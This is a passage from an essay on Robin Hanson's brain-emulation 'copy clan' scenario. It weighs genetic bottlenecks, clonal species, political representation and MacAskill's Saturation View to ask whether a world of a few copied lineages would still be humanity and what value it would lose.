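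FitCoal works from a table of how many genetic variants occur once in the sample, how many occur twice, and so on. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, objected that quite different population histories can produce almost the same table. They simulated genetic data from one such history, which had only a mild decline. Two other methods recovered roughly the right history from the data, but FitCoal inferred a sharp bottleneck. Deng and colleagues also pointed out that Hu and colleagues had found the signal in African populations but not in others. Since the two groups separated less than 100,000 years ago, a real bottleneck 900,000 years ago should appear in both.

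More evidence against the estimate soon followed. Cousins and Durvasula, in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fitted the data worse than one without it. Chris Stringer, who had reviewed the original paper, noted in the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* that several sites have evidence of humans living there during the period.

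The original team has since defended its result. In *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) checked FitCoal against ten billion simulations and found that it reliably recovers the bottleneck, while the program that Deng and colleagues used to construct their alternative history does not. This shows that FitCoal can find a real bottleneck, but it is less clear that the test answers the worry that FitCoal could also find one that never happened.

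A different reconstruction also includes a bottleneck, but an earlier one that affected only part of the ancestry. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) inferred in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* that two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. One contributed roughly 80% of modern ancestry and the other 20%. The larger contributor went through a strong bottleneck just after the split. If this is right, the descendants of the people who survived the bottleneck later mixed with people whose ancestors had not gone through it.

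The figure of 1,280 is therefore too uncertain to support much of the argument. Even if it is correct, it is an awkward precedent for Hanson's side, because Hu and colleagues suggest that a new species emerged at about the same time. If so, the lineage survived but may have become a different kind of human.

### The elephant seals

The northern elephant seal is a better-documented case. Commercial hunters killed most of the species between 1810 and 1860, and by the 1890s people thought it was extinct. A small group had survived on Guadalupe Island, off Mexico, and grew to about 350 animals by 1922 and around 225,000 by 2010. Hoffman, Vendrami and colleagues (2024), in *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event*, estimate that the effective population fell to six, which they think is consistent with an older estimate of 20 to 100 living seals.

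The recovered seals are still northern elephant seals by any ordinary standard. Hoffman and colleagues found no effect of inbreeding on body mass, blubber thickness or susceptibility to disease in 219 animals. But the seals lost genetic variety. Twenty northern seals had about 1.2 million variable sites in their genomes, compared with 14.9 million in twenty southern elephant seals, a sister species that avoided such a crash. Some of that gap may be older than the hunting, because the team also inferred that the northern population was small at the end of the last ice age.

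The seals' survival also took luck. In simulations, 41% of populations died out when the habitat could support only 250 animals during the bottleneck, and 98% died out when it could support only 100. When the team removed harmful mutations from the simulations, none died out. A species can therefore survive descent from a few dozen animals, as the seals did, and emulations wouldn't face the main biological danger, because a copy doesn't inherit the same faulty gene from two related parents.

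### What sex does that copying does not

The seals had a second advantage that copy clans would lack. Every pup was a new combination of its parents' genes, produced by a reshuffling that biologists call recombination. Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes, and a parent passes on one member of each pair, so one person can produce 2²³, or about 8.4 million, different sets. A couple could in principle have about 70 trillion genetically different children, even before counting the exchange of segments within each pair. A trillion people descended from one couple could therefore all have different genomes, while a trillion members of two copy clans would descend from just two genomes.

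Recombination rearranges the variants that survive a bottleneck but can't bring back those that were lost, which takes new mutations and a great deal of time. A breeding population also keeps losing variety by chance. If variety is measured as the probability that two randomly chosen copies of a gene differ, a population with an effective size of N loses on average 1/(2N) of its remaining variety each generation. At an effective size of six, that is about 8% per generation, or roughly 40% over the six generations that Hoffman and colleagues assign to the seals' bottleneck.

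Exact copying avoids this loss. A thousand clans can preserve a thousand starting minds indefinitely, as long as each clan keeps at least one member or saved state. But copying adds no new starting minds. Although members of a clan may grow apart through experience, each begins with the mind of an adult who already existed.

### A clone that spread around the world

The marbled crayfish is closer to a copy clan than the seals are, because it reproduces from unfertilised eggs and its young are genetically uniform. People first noticed it in the German aquarium trade. All known marbled crayfish can probably be traced to a population founded in 1995, according to *Genome analysis of the monoclonal marbled crayfish reveals genetic separation*.

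Evolutionary theory gives reasons to expect such a lineage to do badly, because a population without genetic variety is less able to adapt. Yet *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* reports that the crayfish arrived on the island around 2005 and had spread widely around the capital by 2008. The species now has stable populations in more than twenty countries, as *Dnmt1 mediates epigenetic restriction of invasive traits in clonal crayfish* reports, and 70% of the plants in one global database of invasive species are also clonal. A successful type that can reproduce without a partner can evidently spread very fast, as the best lawyer's clan does, but thirty years is too short to show that the crayfish will last.

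Biologists decided that the marbled crayfish, a clone, was a new species, *Procambarus virginalis*. It descends from the slough crayfish of Florida and Georgia, which reproduces sexually. *The marbled crayfish as a paradigm for saltational speciation* separates the two because the clone can't interbreed with its parent species, has a single origin, lives elsewhere, and has shared traits that set it apart. The two groups are therefore likely to evolve in different directions.

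A copy clan would meet several of these criteria. Its members couldn't have children with biological humans, would all come from one person, and would live in data centres. Read literally, the criteria might make every clan a separate species. But the crayfish also differ from their parent species in their genes and in how they grow and reproduce, whereas an emulated lawyer would at first have the same mind as the woman she was copied from. It would be odd to say that she stopped being part of humanity when she was scanned. The crayfish case is more worrying in the long run, because it suggests that groups that no longer mix may gradually stop being one kind.

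### Cells from one woman

HeLa cells are an even narrower case of human descent. They come from a tumour that doctors removed from Henrietta Lacks, and laboratories around the world have grown them ever since. In 1991, the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that the cells were a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*. As Discover's *No Longer Human* explains, the name combines "HeLa" with a Greek word for a cell and the surname of the geneticist Stanley Gartler. Two of the reasons for the proposal, according to the blog post *Meet Henrietta Lacks or Helacyton gartleri* (2006), are that the cells can divide indefinitely and that they have a different number of chromosomes from normal human cells. Few biologists have taken up the name. Van Valen edited the journal that published the proposal, although he said the paper had gone through independent review.

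However they are classified, HeLa cells are alive, numerous and descended from a human being. If everybody died tomorrow and the cells went on growing in an automated laboratory, nobody would say that humanity had survived, so descent from a human is not enough. But the cells have no minds, while each emulated lawyer would have the mind of an adult woman. HeLa is therefore a strong objection to relying on ancestry alone, but hardly an objection to Hanson, who also relies on what emulations are like.

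### Where new originals would come from

Copy clans would need some replacement for recombination to produce new kinds of people. In his main scenario, Hanson assumes that emulations are hard to modify. Their owners can copy them, erase them or change their speed, but can otherwise make only small adjustments. He lists mind merging as a possible variation, and this might allow two clans to have something like a child. Peter Gerdes, a reader of Caplan's post, suggested that a civilisation able to scan brains should be able to assemble a human genome and bring biological people back. Those people could have children in the usual way, and some of the children could become originals.

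The simplest source of new clans would be living biological humans. As long as they kept having children, there would be new people to scan. If they died out and nobody could merge minds or recreate them, the number of clans could never rise, and it would fall whenever a clan lost its last member and its last saved state. That might not matter for a very long time if the clans came from eight billion originals. But if there were only forty, the extinction of biological humans, which Hanson counted as a loss of a tenth of a point, would also end the main supply of new kinds of people.

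## The view that a selected few cannot stand for humanity

Someone could agree that every copy of the lawyer is a human being and still deny that a thousand clans are humanity. If the biological population died out and only the clans remained, more than eight billion people would have left nobody behind. The survivors would all descend from a thousand people whom employers had found it profitable to copy. The objection rests on four premises:

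1. Humanity is a collective of many persons and peoples, as well as a kind of mind.
2. If only part of a collective survives, the collective survives only if that part represents it.
3. A part represents the whole only if it resembles the whole or the whole authorised it.
4. The people whom employers choose to copy don't resemble humanity, and humanity didn't authorise them.

If all four are true, then in a world with only clans, humanity has ended, even though one part of it has done extremely well.

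This argument is a reconstruction, and neither Hughes nor the philosopher Johann Frick makes all of it. Hughes called Hanson's scenario elitist. Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

### What Hughes objected to

In his 2006 exchange with Hanson, Hughes complained mainly about wealth and power. He felt that "unaccountable elites" already controlled his political institutions, and he expected Hanson's scenario to make such inequalities more extreme. He came closer to the argument above when he compared the scenario to a runaway AI made up of "individual viral egos" and classed it as an existential risk. But his remedies were redistribution and limits on copying, and he didn't discuss whether a few clans could represent everyone else.

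Hanson replied that he had said nothing about a ruling elite. In his scenario, the copies are poor and many uncopied people live well on their investments. The successful originals gain descendants but little else, so any elitism in the scenario is about ancestry.

Hanson expected the "rich but marginalized lineage" of uncopied people to continue as a declining fraction of the population, which can still be billions of people. His wording makes being marginalized sound like a choice. But the first people to be copied have an advantage, so a lawyer who is as good as the one copied first, but who reached the scanner a year later, might have no choice.

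### Lottery, election or productivity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished four senses of "represent" in 1967. A representative may resemble the people she represents, as a good sample does. She may have their authority, usually through a procedure such as an election, which may also let them remove her. She may stand for them as a symbol, which works to the extent that they accept her as one. Or she may act for them, by serving their interests.

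Suppose that scanners can only ever take 1,000 people and that somebody has to decide how to choose them.

A lottery among everyone alive would produce the group most like humanity. Of 1,000 originals, about half would be female, nearly 300 would be children and around 180 would come from India. Small peoples could still be left out. A people of eight million is about a thousandth of the world's population, so the chance that 1,000 random draws would include none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With forty draws, the chance is 96%.

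A lottery can also confer authority if people agree to it beforehand. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly of unelected lay people designed a new voting system on behalf of the province. But the public kept the final say, and the proposal fell short of the 60% it needed in a referendum. If a lottery decided who would have descendants, the people who weren't drawn could not reject the result a generation later.

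The same difficulty weakens an election. A worldwide vote would give the 1,000 winners a kind of authority, though they would probably be famous, admired people and far from a representative sample. But people who lose an ordinary election can accept the result partly because they will be around for the next one, whereas a choice of ancestors can't be reversed. A small people whose candidates all lost could reasonably say that it had never agreed to let a majority decide whether it continued.

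Choosing by productivity does worst on both tests. In 2007, Hanson thought there might be almost no emulated children, and far more emulated men than women because most of the highest achievers are men. He later described the demand for men and women as only "modestly unequal". The first emulations could also be a very odd sample of humanity. In a footnote to his 1994 article, Hanson suggested that many of them might be cryonics patients, people who had arranged to be frozen after death, if it was easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains.

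A client who hires a lawyer to check a lease has agreed to pay for that work, but he hasn't appointed her to carry on the human race in his place. A defender of the market might argue that clients do authorise the originals, since each purchase is a small vote for the lawyer's clan, but clients with more money would have more of these votes.

A few people can stand for humanity symbolically, without resembling it or winning a vote, if the rest of the world accepts them in that role. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments agreed to regard astronauts as "envoys of mankind", although the first ones were mostly military pilots from two countries. The originals could stand for humanity in the same way, but people would have to accept them knowing that these envoys were going to replace them, which is a lot to ask.

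Pitkin herself thought that what representatives do matters more than what they look like. This is awkward for the argument because it suggests a way to represent humanity that the third premise leaves out. The clans could manage uncopied people's savings, protect their homes and keep their scans safe. They might even benefit these people after death. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively allow that people may be able to benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes, promoting their values or building replicas of them. Replicas could bring back some of the missing people. Without them, the clans could still settle uncopied people's affairs, as good executors do, but couldn't continue their lives.

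### Do survivors have to represent anyone?

The second premise looks weaker still. Suppose that a plague kills nine-tenths of a town and spares mostly the young and well fed. The survivors aren't typical of the town, and the dead never authorised them to do anything. Yet if they reopen the school, marry one another and resume debating local issues, most people would say that the town had survived. Now suppose that everyone in a country dies except the members of its fairly elected parliament, who are a perfect cross-section of the public. They are both authorised and typical, but whether the country survives still depends on what they do next.

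In both cases, whether the survivors carry on a common life seems to matter more than whether they represented the others. The argument would be stronger if its second premise required a common life to continue. It would then depend less on how employers chose the originals and more on how the clans relate to one another. A thousand people picked from a thousand workplaces might have almost no shared life to continue. If employers copied whole teams, some friendships and working habits would survive, but a work team is a very small part of a society.

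### Whether humanity's value depends on many lineages

Even if humanity is a collective, a single clan might be able to preserve what people value about it. Frick's account gives some support to this idea. He contrasts two reasons for wanting humanity to survive. The first is that more happy lives would be lived. He favours the second, that people should sustain humanity because it is valuable in itself. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reports in *‘Humanity’* that he finds this value in capacities such as complex language, moral reasoning, science, music and a sense of history. He also thinks that cherishing something doesn't require wanting more of it, so making a trillion lawyers instead of a billion would not, by itself, honour humanity any better.

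One clan would have all these capacities to some degree, but only one person's talent for each. If the lawyer can't sing, neither can anyone else in the clan at first. Frick wants humanity to flourish, so he would have a reason to prefer enough originals to do science and music well. That might take dozens or hundreds of originals, but it wouldn't require descendants from every people, let alone every family.

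Frick also imagines human generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of the ones before. He thinks the species would survive but that much of what we mean by humanity would be lost. The clans would do better, because their members would personally remember the old world, though from only a thousand points of view.

Finneron-Burns points out a gap in Frick's position. Someone can cherish the Great Sphinx without wanting a second one, but people die, so preserving humanity requires creating new people. She compares humanity to a forest, which lasts only if new trees replace the old, and asks how many trees a forest needs. Her comparison allows for copy clans, since people call a grove of aspens a wood even when its thousands of trunks are a single plant.

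She holds that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, so it would end if emulations replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. That would be true even if they were copied from eight billion people. One of her reasons is more useful to the argument that a few people cannot stand for humanity. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she suggests that it may matter *to us* that humans are the ones doing these things, because we feel kinship with our own kind. If kinship is a good reason to care who survives, it is hard to see why it should apply only to the species. A Basque or a Samoan could want some of the survivors to be Basque or Samoan for much the same reason.

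In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) approached the question through people's present lives. By "afterlife" he means the life that others go on living after one's own death. He conjectures that people would stop valuing many of their activities if they knew that humanity was about to end. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare describes one of his cases, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which the whole world has become infertile. Nobody has to die early, but people lose interest even in food, sex and art. In a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler argues that, in a specific sense, humanity's survival matters more to us than our own.

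Scheffler's view seems to help Hanson. A teacher with no children doesn't usually find her work pointless, because other people's children will grow up. If Scheffler is right, she relies on other people living after her, whoever their parents are, so she might take the same comfort in a thousand clans. But other people's children include her pupils, her neighbours' children and perhaps her nieces. Nobody knows how she would feel if they were all going to die out too and only copies of strangers would be left.

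Scheffler later set out his reasons for caring about the future in more detail. In a review, Greaves lists them as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. They don't all bear on the number of originals in the same way:

- *Interest.* Many activities are worth doing partly because humanity will continue afterwards. A cancer researcher's work would lose much of its point if everybody became software, however many originals there were, while a mathematician's might lose none.
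- *Love.* People can care about humanity itself. Whether a few clans would satisfy that depends on whether a person loves a kind of creature or a particular crowd of peoples with a history.
- *Valuation.* People want the things they value to last. Someone who values the variety of peoples therefore has a reason to want many of them to continue.
- *Reciprocity.* Later generations depend on earlier ones for their existence, and earlier generations depend on later ones to give their efforts a point. A few clans could keep up their side of this.

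Reasons of valuation give the argument its best support, but they depend on what people actually value. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) connects them with a conservative disposition to sustain what we already care about. He writes of wanting the chain of human generations to continue in conditions where people can flourish. Taken literally, a chain of generations requires births, and copying adults produces none. But the phrase does not require every family to have a place in the chain, so neither Frick nor Scheffler gives everyone a reason to insist on many lineages.

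### Most family lines end anyway

A natural reply to the whole argument is that most people who ever lived probably have no living descendants, and nobody concludes that humanity ended with them. A simple model shows roughly how common this is. Suppose that the population is stable and that the number of an adult's children who themselves reach adulthood varies at random around an average of two. Let q be the chance that the adult's line eventually dies out. That happens only if the line of every child dies out, and if the numbers of children follow a Poisson distribution (the usual one for random counts), then

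q = e^(2(q − 1))

The solution below 1 is about 0.20, so about a fifth of adults leave no lasting line. Through much of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, so about 60% of everyone born would have no descendants in the long run. The true figure would be higher if some families were consistently larger than others.

The other 40% are the reason this did humanity no harm. Each person has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. Thirty-three generations back, a family tree has more than eight billion places, far more than the number of people alive at the time, so the same ancestors fill many places and everyone's trees overlap. When one person's line ended, their brothers and cousins usually continued the family, and the descendants of those relatives married into other families. In the clan world, only about one person in eight million has descendants,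 and the brothers and cousins of the rest leave none either.

The people who would lose their descendants mostly lived recently. Anyone in the distant past who is an ancestor of everybody alive today is also an ancestor of every original, and would have more descendants than ever. The family lines that would end are those that branched off over the last few thousand years, including nearly all the families that people now think of as their own.

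The ordinary case differs from the clans in speed as well as in mixing. If a disaster left a thousand survivors who found one another and had children, the change would be sudden and terrible, but after some generations their descendants would share most of the survivors as ancestors and could become a people. The comparison with past lineages holds fairly well here, as it does for species that have passed through population bottlenecks. If biological humans instead dwindled over three centuries while the clans grew, people would have time to befriend the clans, teach them, object and bargain. The thousand lines would still be separate at the end, though, so the comparison holds for the pace of the change but not for its result.

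If lineages end within a few years and no mixing follows, the comparison fails. Past lines disappeared one at a time into a population that kept mixing, whereas nearly all of these would end together, alongside a population that didn't mix. The clans might experience the decline as much slower, since five years would feel like five thousand to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. But a slow decline helps people only if they have time to respond, and biological humans would have only the five years.

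### Living on beside the clans

The other obvious reply is that biological humans may not die out. The argument then fails, because it concerns a world in which only part of humanity survives. Eight billion people living on their investments would still be the same collective as before, whatever the clans were. But they would need to remain numerous enough to keep their societies going. Finneron-Burns imagines a man and a woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population, and concludes that humanity is over although humans still exist.

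This reply works only for as long as the arrangement lasts. Hanson expects humans to live comfortably on the margins, but he also roughly suggests, from the lengths of earlier economic eras, that the age of emulations might last only a year or two of human time. Humans could therefore be safe throughout the period he forecasts and still be in danger in the third year. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a more durable arrangement, though they don't firmly endorse it. They think a case can be made that existing humanity should control a significant share of all natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, and that this share should be widely distributed. If lineages are already ending within a few years, neither the forecast nor the guarantee will help unless somebody enforces the guarantee in time.

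### One copy, one vote

While both groups exist, who speaks for humanity is also a practical question about votes. Suppose that every emulation has one vote and that hardware costs $1 a year per emulation, as in Hanson's example of John Smith. Someone could then outvote eight billion humans, without persuading any voters, by running slightly more than eight billion copies of himself. If the copies only had to exist on polling day, the hardware would cost about $22 million, provided that enough of it was for rent.

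In 1994, Hanson wrote that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, and that large families of copies would have obvious candidates to represent them in legislatures. A clan could have a representative who resembled her voters more closely than any past politician resembled theirs. The difficulty is dividing power between clans, and between clans and everyone else.

By the time of *The Age of Em*, Hanson had concluded that one vote per emulation "works badly" and that weighting votes by speed seemed feasible, although it would require intrusive monitoring. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a thousand copies at human speed would cost about as much as one copy at a thousand times that speed, and would have the same total vote. Making many slow copies before an election would therefore give nobody an advantage over someone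 with the same budget, but people who could pay for more computing would still get more votes. If biological humans' votes were weighted by their natural speed, eight million emulations running a thousand times faster could match the votes of all eight billion humans.

Bostrom and Shulman write that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. Without regulation, they expect whatever reproduces fastest in the short run to override the values of existing governments and electorates. They also hold that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence, but that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, such as an equal vote for every copy. There could be strong practical reasons to limit the political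 power of illegally mass-produced copies, because this would remove much of the incentive to make them.

That rule would penalise copies for something their maker did. Limiting the copying itself avoids this, but it also prevents lives that might have been good.

The two-chamber legislature that Hughes suggested would divide power differently, by counting bodies in one chamber and personalities in the other. The novelist David Brin, commenting on the debate, liked the idea as a way to represent "many styles of who we are". Suppose there are a thousand clans with a billion members each, alongside eight billion biological humans. The clans would have more than 99% of the votes in the first chamber, but only a thousand votes against eight billion in the second. If each chamber could block the other, neither group could impose its will, though they might agree on very little. After the biological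 humans died out, the second chamber would protect small clans from large ones, as long as everyone agreed on which copies shared a personality.

A voting rule could also supply some of the authority that the labour market doesn't. If the world's present population voted on how many copies each person could have and what the clans owed everyone else, the originals would at least become ancestors under terms that most people accepted. The vote would have to happen before the copying began, while people who weren't going to be copied still made up nearly all of the electorate.

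## The view that humanity would survive but lose much of its value

Suppose the clans count as humanity and all their members have good lives. Whether the world would still have lost much of its value depends largely on how much value a good life adds to a world that already contains many like it.

### Why adding up welfare favours copying

The simplest theory is the total view, which ranks futures by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On this view, it doesn't matter whether two equally happy people are alike. Suppose a year of the contract lawyer's life contains 10 units of welfare, a year of her rival's contains 9.9, and both need the same hardware. Anyone with a fixed amount of hardware would get the most welfare by running only copies of the lawyer. Employers in Hanson's scenario would also copy whoever was slightly better at the job, although the best worker may not be the person who enjoys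 life most.

Making copies would also take less work than emulating new people. In *Replication Ethics* (2017), the physicist Adrian Kent points out that a million emulations of one person need only one brain scan, and that any work on making the software run more efficiently needs doing only once.

The philosopher William MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft about a theory he developed with Christian Tarsney. A monoculture is a population made up almost entirely of duplicates of one or a few kinds of life. MacAskill compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives, hardly any two people are alike, and the best lives are only modestly better than the worst. Homogeneity has the same number of people, but each is a duplicate of the best-off person in Variety, with the same body, mind and life history.

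Variety seems better to him. But he shows that two principles, which almost all prominent theories accept, together imply the opposite:

- *Pareto.* If the same people exist in two worlds, nobody is worse off in the first than in the second, and somebody is better off, then the first world is better.
- *Anonymity.* If two worlds have the same number of people at each level of welfare, they are equally good.

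A small version of Variety has three people, whose welfare is 8, 9 and 10. If the first two rose to 10 and still led the same kinds of lives, the result would be the world MacAskill calls Variety*. By Pareto, Variety* is better than Variety. The matching version of Homogeneity has three duplicates of the third person. It also has three people at 10, so by Anonymity it is as good as Variety*, and therefore better than Variety.

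This proof doesn't rely on adding up welfare, so rejecting the total view isn't enough to escape it. Theories that rank worlds by average welfare also prefer Homogeneity, as do egalitarian theories, since everyone in Homogeneity is equally well off. MacAskill avoids this conclusion by accepting both principles only when the worlds being compared contain the same kinds of life. The step from Variety to Variety* then still holds, but the step from Variety* to Homogeneity fails.

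### Is variety good in itself?

MacAskill has four arguments for this. He begins by imagining a wonderful moment, perhaps of falling in love or of sudden insight, so good that people would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. If another moment were very slightly better and took the same resources to produce, a civilisation that maximised welfare would produce the better moment almost endlessly and never produce the first. He thinks this would be a tremendous loss. He connects the idea with the principle of plenitude, which he traces to Plato, Plotinus and Leibniz, among others. It holds that a perfectly good and powerful God would create many kinds of worthwhile life, not just the best kind.

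He also argues that if people could live for an extraordinarily long time, most would choose many different wonderful experiences over endlessly repeating the best one, even if they could never get bored. Some utilitarians judge a world by imagining living through everybody's life in turn. Someone who lived all those lives would presumably want variety between them too.

This works less well for copies, because people remember their own pasts, while a copy doesn't remember what the other copies have done since they separated. An online essay, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, uses amnesia to explore how much this matters. Eating the same ice cream twice, with no memory of the first time, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once. This is less obvious for watching a great film twice, and a musician who forgot a song and wrote it again would be in something like a horror story.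 So repetition may matter little for simple pleasures and a lot for creative work. A million lawyers could all enjoy their breakfasts at full value, but if a thousand of them separately wrote the same novel, most of the effort would seem wasted.

A comment on the essay adds that imagining everyone's life in turn can also favour sameness. Someone who wants to keep one religion throughout her life would, by the same reasoning, prefer a world in which everybody shared it.

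MacAskill's third argument compares lives with works of art and achievements. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than a replica, and reaching the South Pole first was a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth time. The comparison is imperfect because a statue doesn't benefit from existing, whereas the thousandth copy of the lawyer may enjoy her life as much as the first.

MacAskill's last argument is that valuing variety also helps avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the total view's implication that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than any utopia. If near-duplicates add less and less value, and barely good experiences cover only a small part of what is possible, then no number of barely good lives could match a varied utopia. But this depends on the assumption about barely good experiences, which he defends partly by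 arguing that it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

People may also like variety for what it leads to. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on John Stuart Mill and Wilhelm von Humboldt to argue that people discover what makes a life good by trying different ways of living and meeting people unlike themselves. Variety may also be a hedge, since nobody knows for certain which lives are best and it would be rash to bet the whole future on one kind.

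MacAskill accepts that variety is useful in both ways but still thinks Homogeneity is worse after allowing for them. Some readers told him they thought Homogeneity was the best possible future. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, a follow-up post from May 2026, he conceded that his theory probably wouldn't persuade them. A reader of the LessWrong version was also unconvinced, because the feeling of loss over the missing moment might itself come from the usefulness of new experiences.

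The right precautions depend on which explanation is correct. If variety is only a hedge, a world of clans could protect itself cheaply by storing everybody's brain scan and running the scans later if its way of life turned out to be a mistake. But storage would not be enough if variety is good in itself, because the stored people would add nothing until their scans were run.

### Does an exact duplicate add anything?

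Suppose two computers run the lawyer's mind through exactly the same hour. This might produce two experiences, or only one with two physical bases. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication, the view that a second brain in the same state has a second experience. If Unification were true instead, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing somebody would be harmless as long as an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed somewhere else. Bostrom also thought the cosmological data made an infinite universe quite likely. In such a universe, every possible human brain state would almost certainly exist somewhere, whatever anyone did. Unification would then imply that nobody could cause any new pain or pleasure, which he finds much harder to believe than Duplication.

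Even if Bostrom is right that the second lawyer lives through a second hour, that hour could be worth less than the first. Kent designed a thought experiment to isolate this question. Alice and many other 21-year-olds are dying of a disease that has left their brains intact, and there is just enough time to scan them. Afterwards, someone can either run Alice's emulated life N times or run the lives of N different people once each. All the lives would be equally good. Each run is sealed off from the others and from the outside world, and all of them use the same random numbers, so Alice's runs never diverge. Nobody can get tired of Alice or learn from the other people, which removes most of the practical reasons for preferring variety.

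Kent calls the view that repeated lives add nothing *replication futility*, and the view that they are worth less than new people's lives *replication inferiority*. He doesn't claim to have a fully satisfactory answer, but he finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He finds no reason to care whether the repeated lives happen at the same time or one after another.

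He suggests that the intuition may be partly about justice, since it seems unfair to give Alice a billion lives and everybody else none. That complaint would apply even if a copy clan's members had nothing in common after the first day. But if each copy is a separate person, nobody in the clan has had more than one life, and it is hard to say who benefited unfairly.

Kent then supposes that once or twice in each run, a spot in Alice's field of vision is briefly the wrong shade. No two runs are now exactly alike, but it would be strange if such a tiny change turned a nearly worthless repeat into a fully valuable life. Anyone who discounts exact duplicates should therefore also discount near-duplicates, and needs a way to judge how similar two lives are, which Kent doesn't supply.

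### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill and Tarsney's Saturation View outlines such a measure. In the Forethought draft, every experience belongs to a type, which depends on qualities such as whether it is joyful or calm, whether it is visual or auditory, how complex it is and what it is about. How good the experience is is not part of its type. The types form a landscape, with similar types close together.

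An experience adds intensity to its own type in proportion to its welfare, and a smaller amount to types nearby. A function f then converts the intensity at each point into value. The function always rises as intensity increases, but more and more slowly, and it never passes a fixed ceiling. The value of the world is the sum over the whole landscape. Leaving out suffering, and treating the landscape as a set of separate points, this is:

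I(s) = u₁k(t₁, s) + u₂k(t₂, s) + …

V = the sum of f(I(s)) over every type s

Here u₁ is the welfare of the first experience and t₁ is its type. The weight k is 1 at the experience's own type and falls to 0 beyond a certain distance. The full theory uses an integral because the landscape is continuous, and it allows some regions to hold more value than others. By default, it treats suffering the same way and subtracts the result.

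The draft's simplest illustration represents the landscape as a grid of nine cells, each contributing at most 1 to the total value. A good experience adds intensity to its own cell and the neighbouring ones. Duplicates of a single experience can reach at most six cells, so a monoculture is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

A larger example shows more clearly what is at stake with clans. It uses the function f(x) = x/(x + 100), chosen only for illustration, and a million lives of welfare 1. Each life counts as a single unit belonging to one type, and the types are assumed to be too far apart to affect each other.

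| Number of types | Lives of each type | Value of each type | Value of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 25,000 | 0.996 | 39.8 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.909 | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.0099 | 9,901 |

On the total view, all four worlds are equally good. On the Saturation View with this function, a thousand clans of duplicates have about 9% of the value of a million different people. Making more copies would add little, because the total value of a thousand types can never exceed 1,000. Even a trillion lives, or a million lives of unimaginable bliss, would have a value just below 1,000.

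The 100 in the formula is the intensity at which a type reaches half its maximum value, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were a million instead, the thousand clans would keep 99.9% of the value of a million different people.

By default, MacAskill wants value to rise almost in a straight line with the number of similar experiences until there are a great many of them, so that the theory agrees with the total view in ordinary cases. In the draft, he mentions as one possibility that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of replicas to get more than halfway to the ceiling. On that figure, even a trillion duplicate lawyers would lose almost nothing through repetition. But in a short summary, Forethought's *The Saturation View*, he writes that further near-duplicates become less and less valuable once an experience has already occurred millions of times. A large clan would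 reach that point early on. The theory therefore gives a reason to worry about copy clans, but MacAskill hasn't committed to a number for how large they would have to be.

### Clan members who live different lives

The table treats each clan as a set of duplicates, but real clan members would share a past and then live separately. This matters because the default version of the theory counts experiences rather than whole lives.

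MacAskill prefers counting experiences to counting whole lives, mainly because counting whole lives would mean helping people with very unusual lives ahead of people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off and stood to gain more. In a world of clans, members of the largest clan might always be helped last. Counting experiences reduces this problem, since a person from a large clan can still have an experience that few others have had.

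Two copies of the lawyer might spend the next ten years in different trades and cities, though how far they would diverge is a separate question. If the members of each of the thousand clans spread out evenly over 100 distant types, there would be 100,000 types with ten lives each. Their total value would be about 9,091, or 92% of the value of a million different people. If each clan covered only ten types, the total would be 5,000.

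Biological people also have many similar experiences. Billions of them have enjoyed a hot bath or felt relieved at the end of a working day. Copying makes a population less valuable only to the extent that its experiences are more alike than those of the people who might have lived instead. Spurs are probably the worst case. If a thousand of them started from the same saved state and spent their single hour checking nearly identical leases, their experiences would be almost the same.

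A reader of MacAskill's blog suggested that variety might matter because it improves people's lives, rather than as a value in itself. If friendship is part of a good life, and friendship with a duplicate of oneself is worth less, then the people in Homogeneity would have worse lives than the example assumes. The total view could then count against copying one person endlessly. It might still support copying a whole varied community repeatedly, which the reader found much less disturbing. Employers who copied entire teams would do something similar on a small scale.

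### Better for nobody

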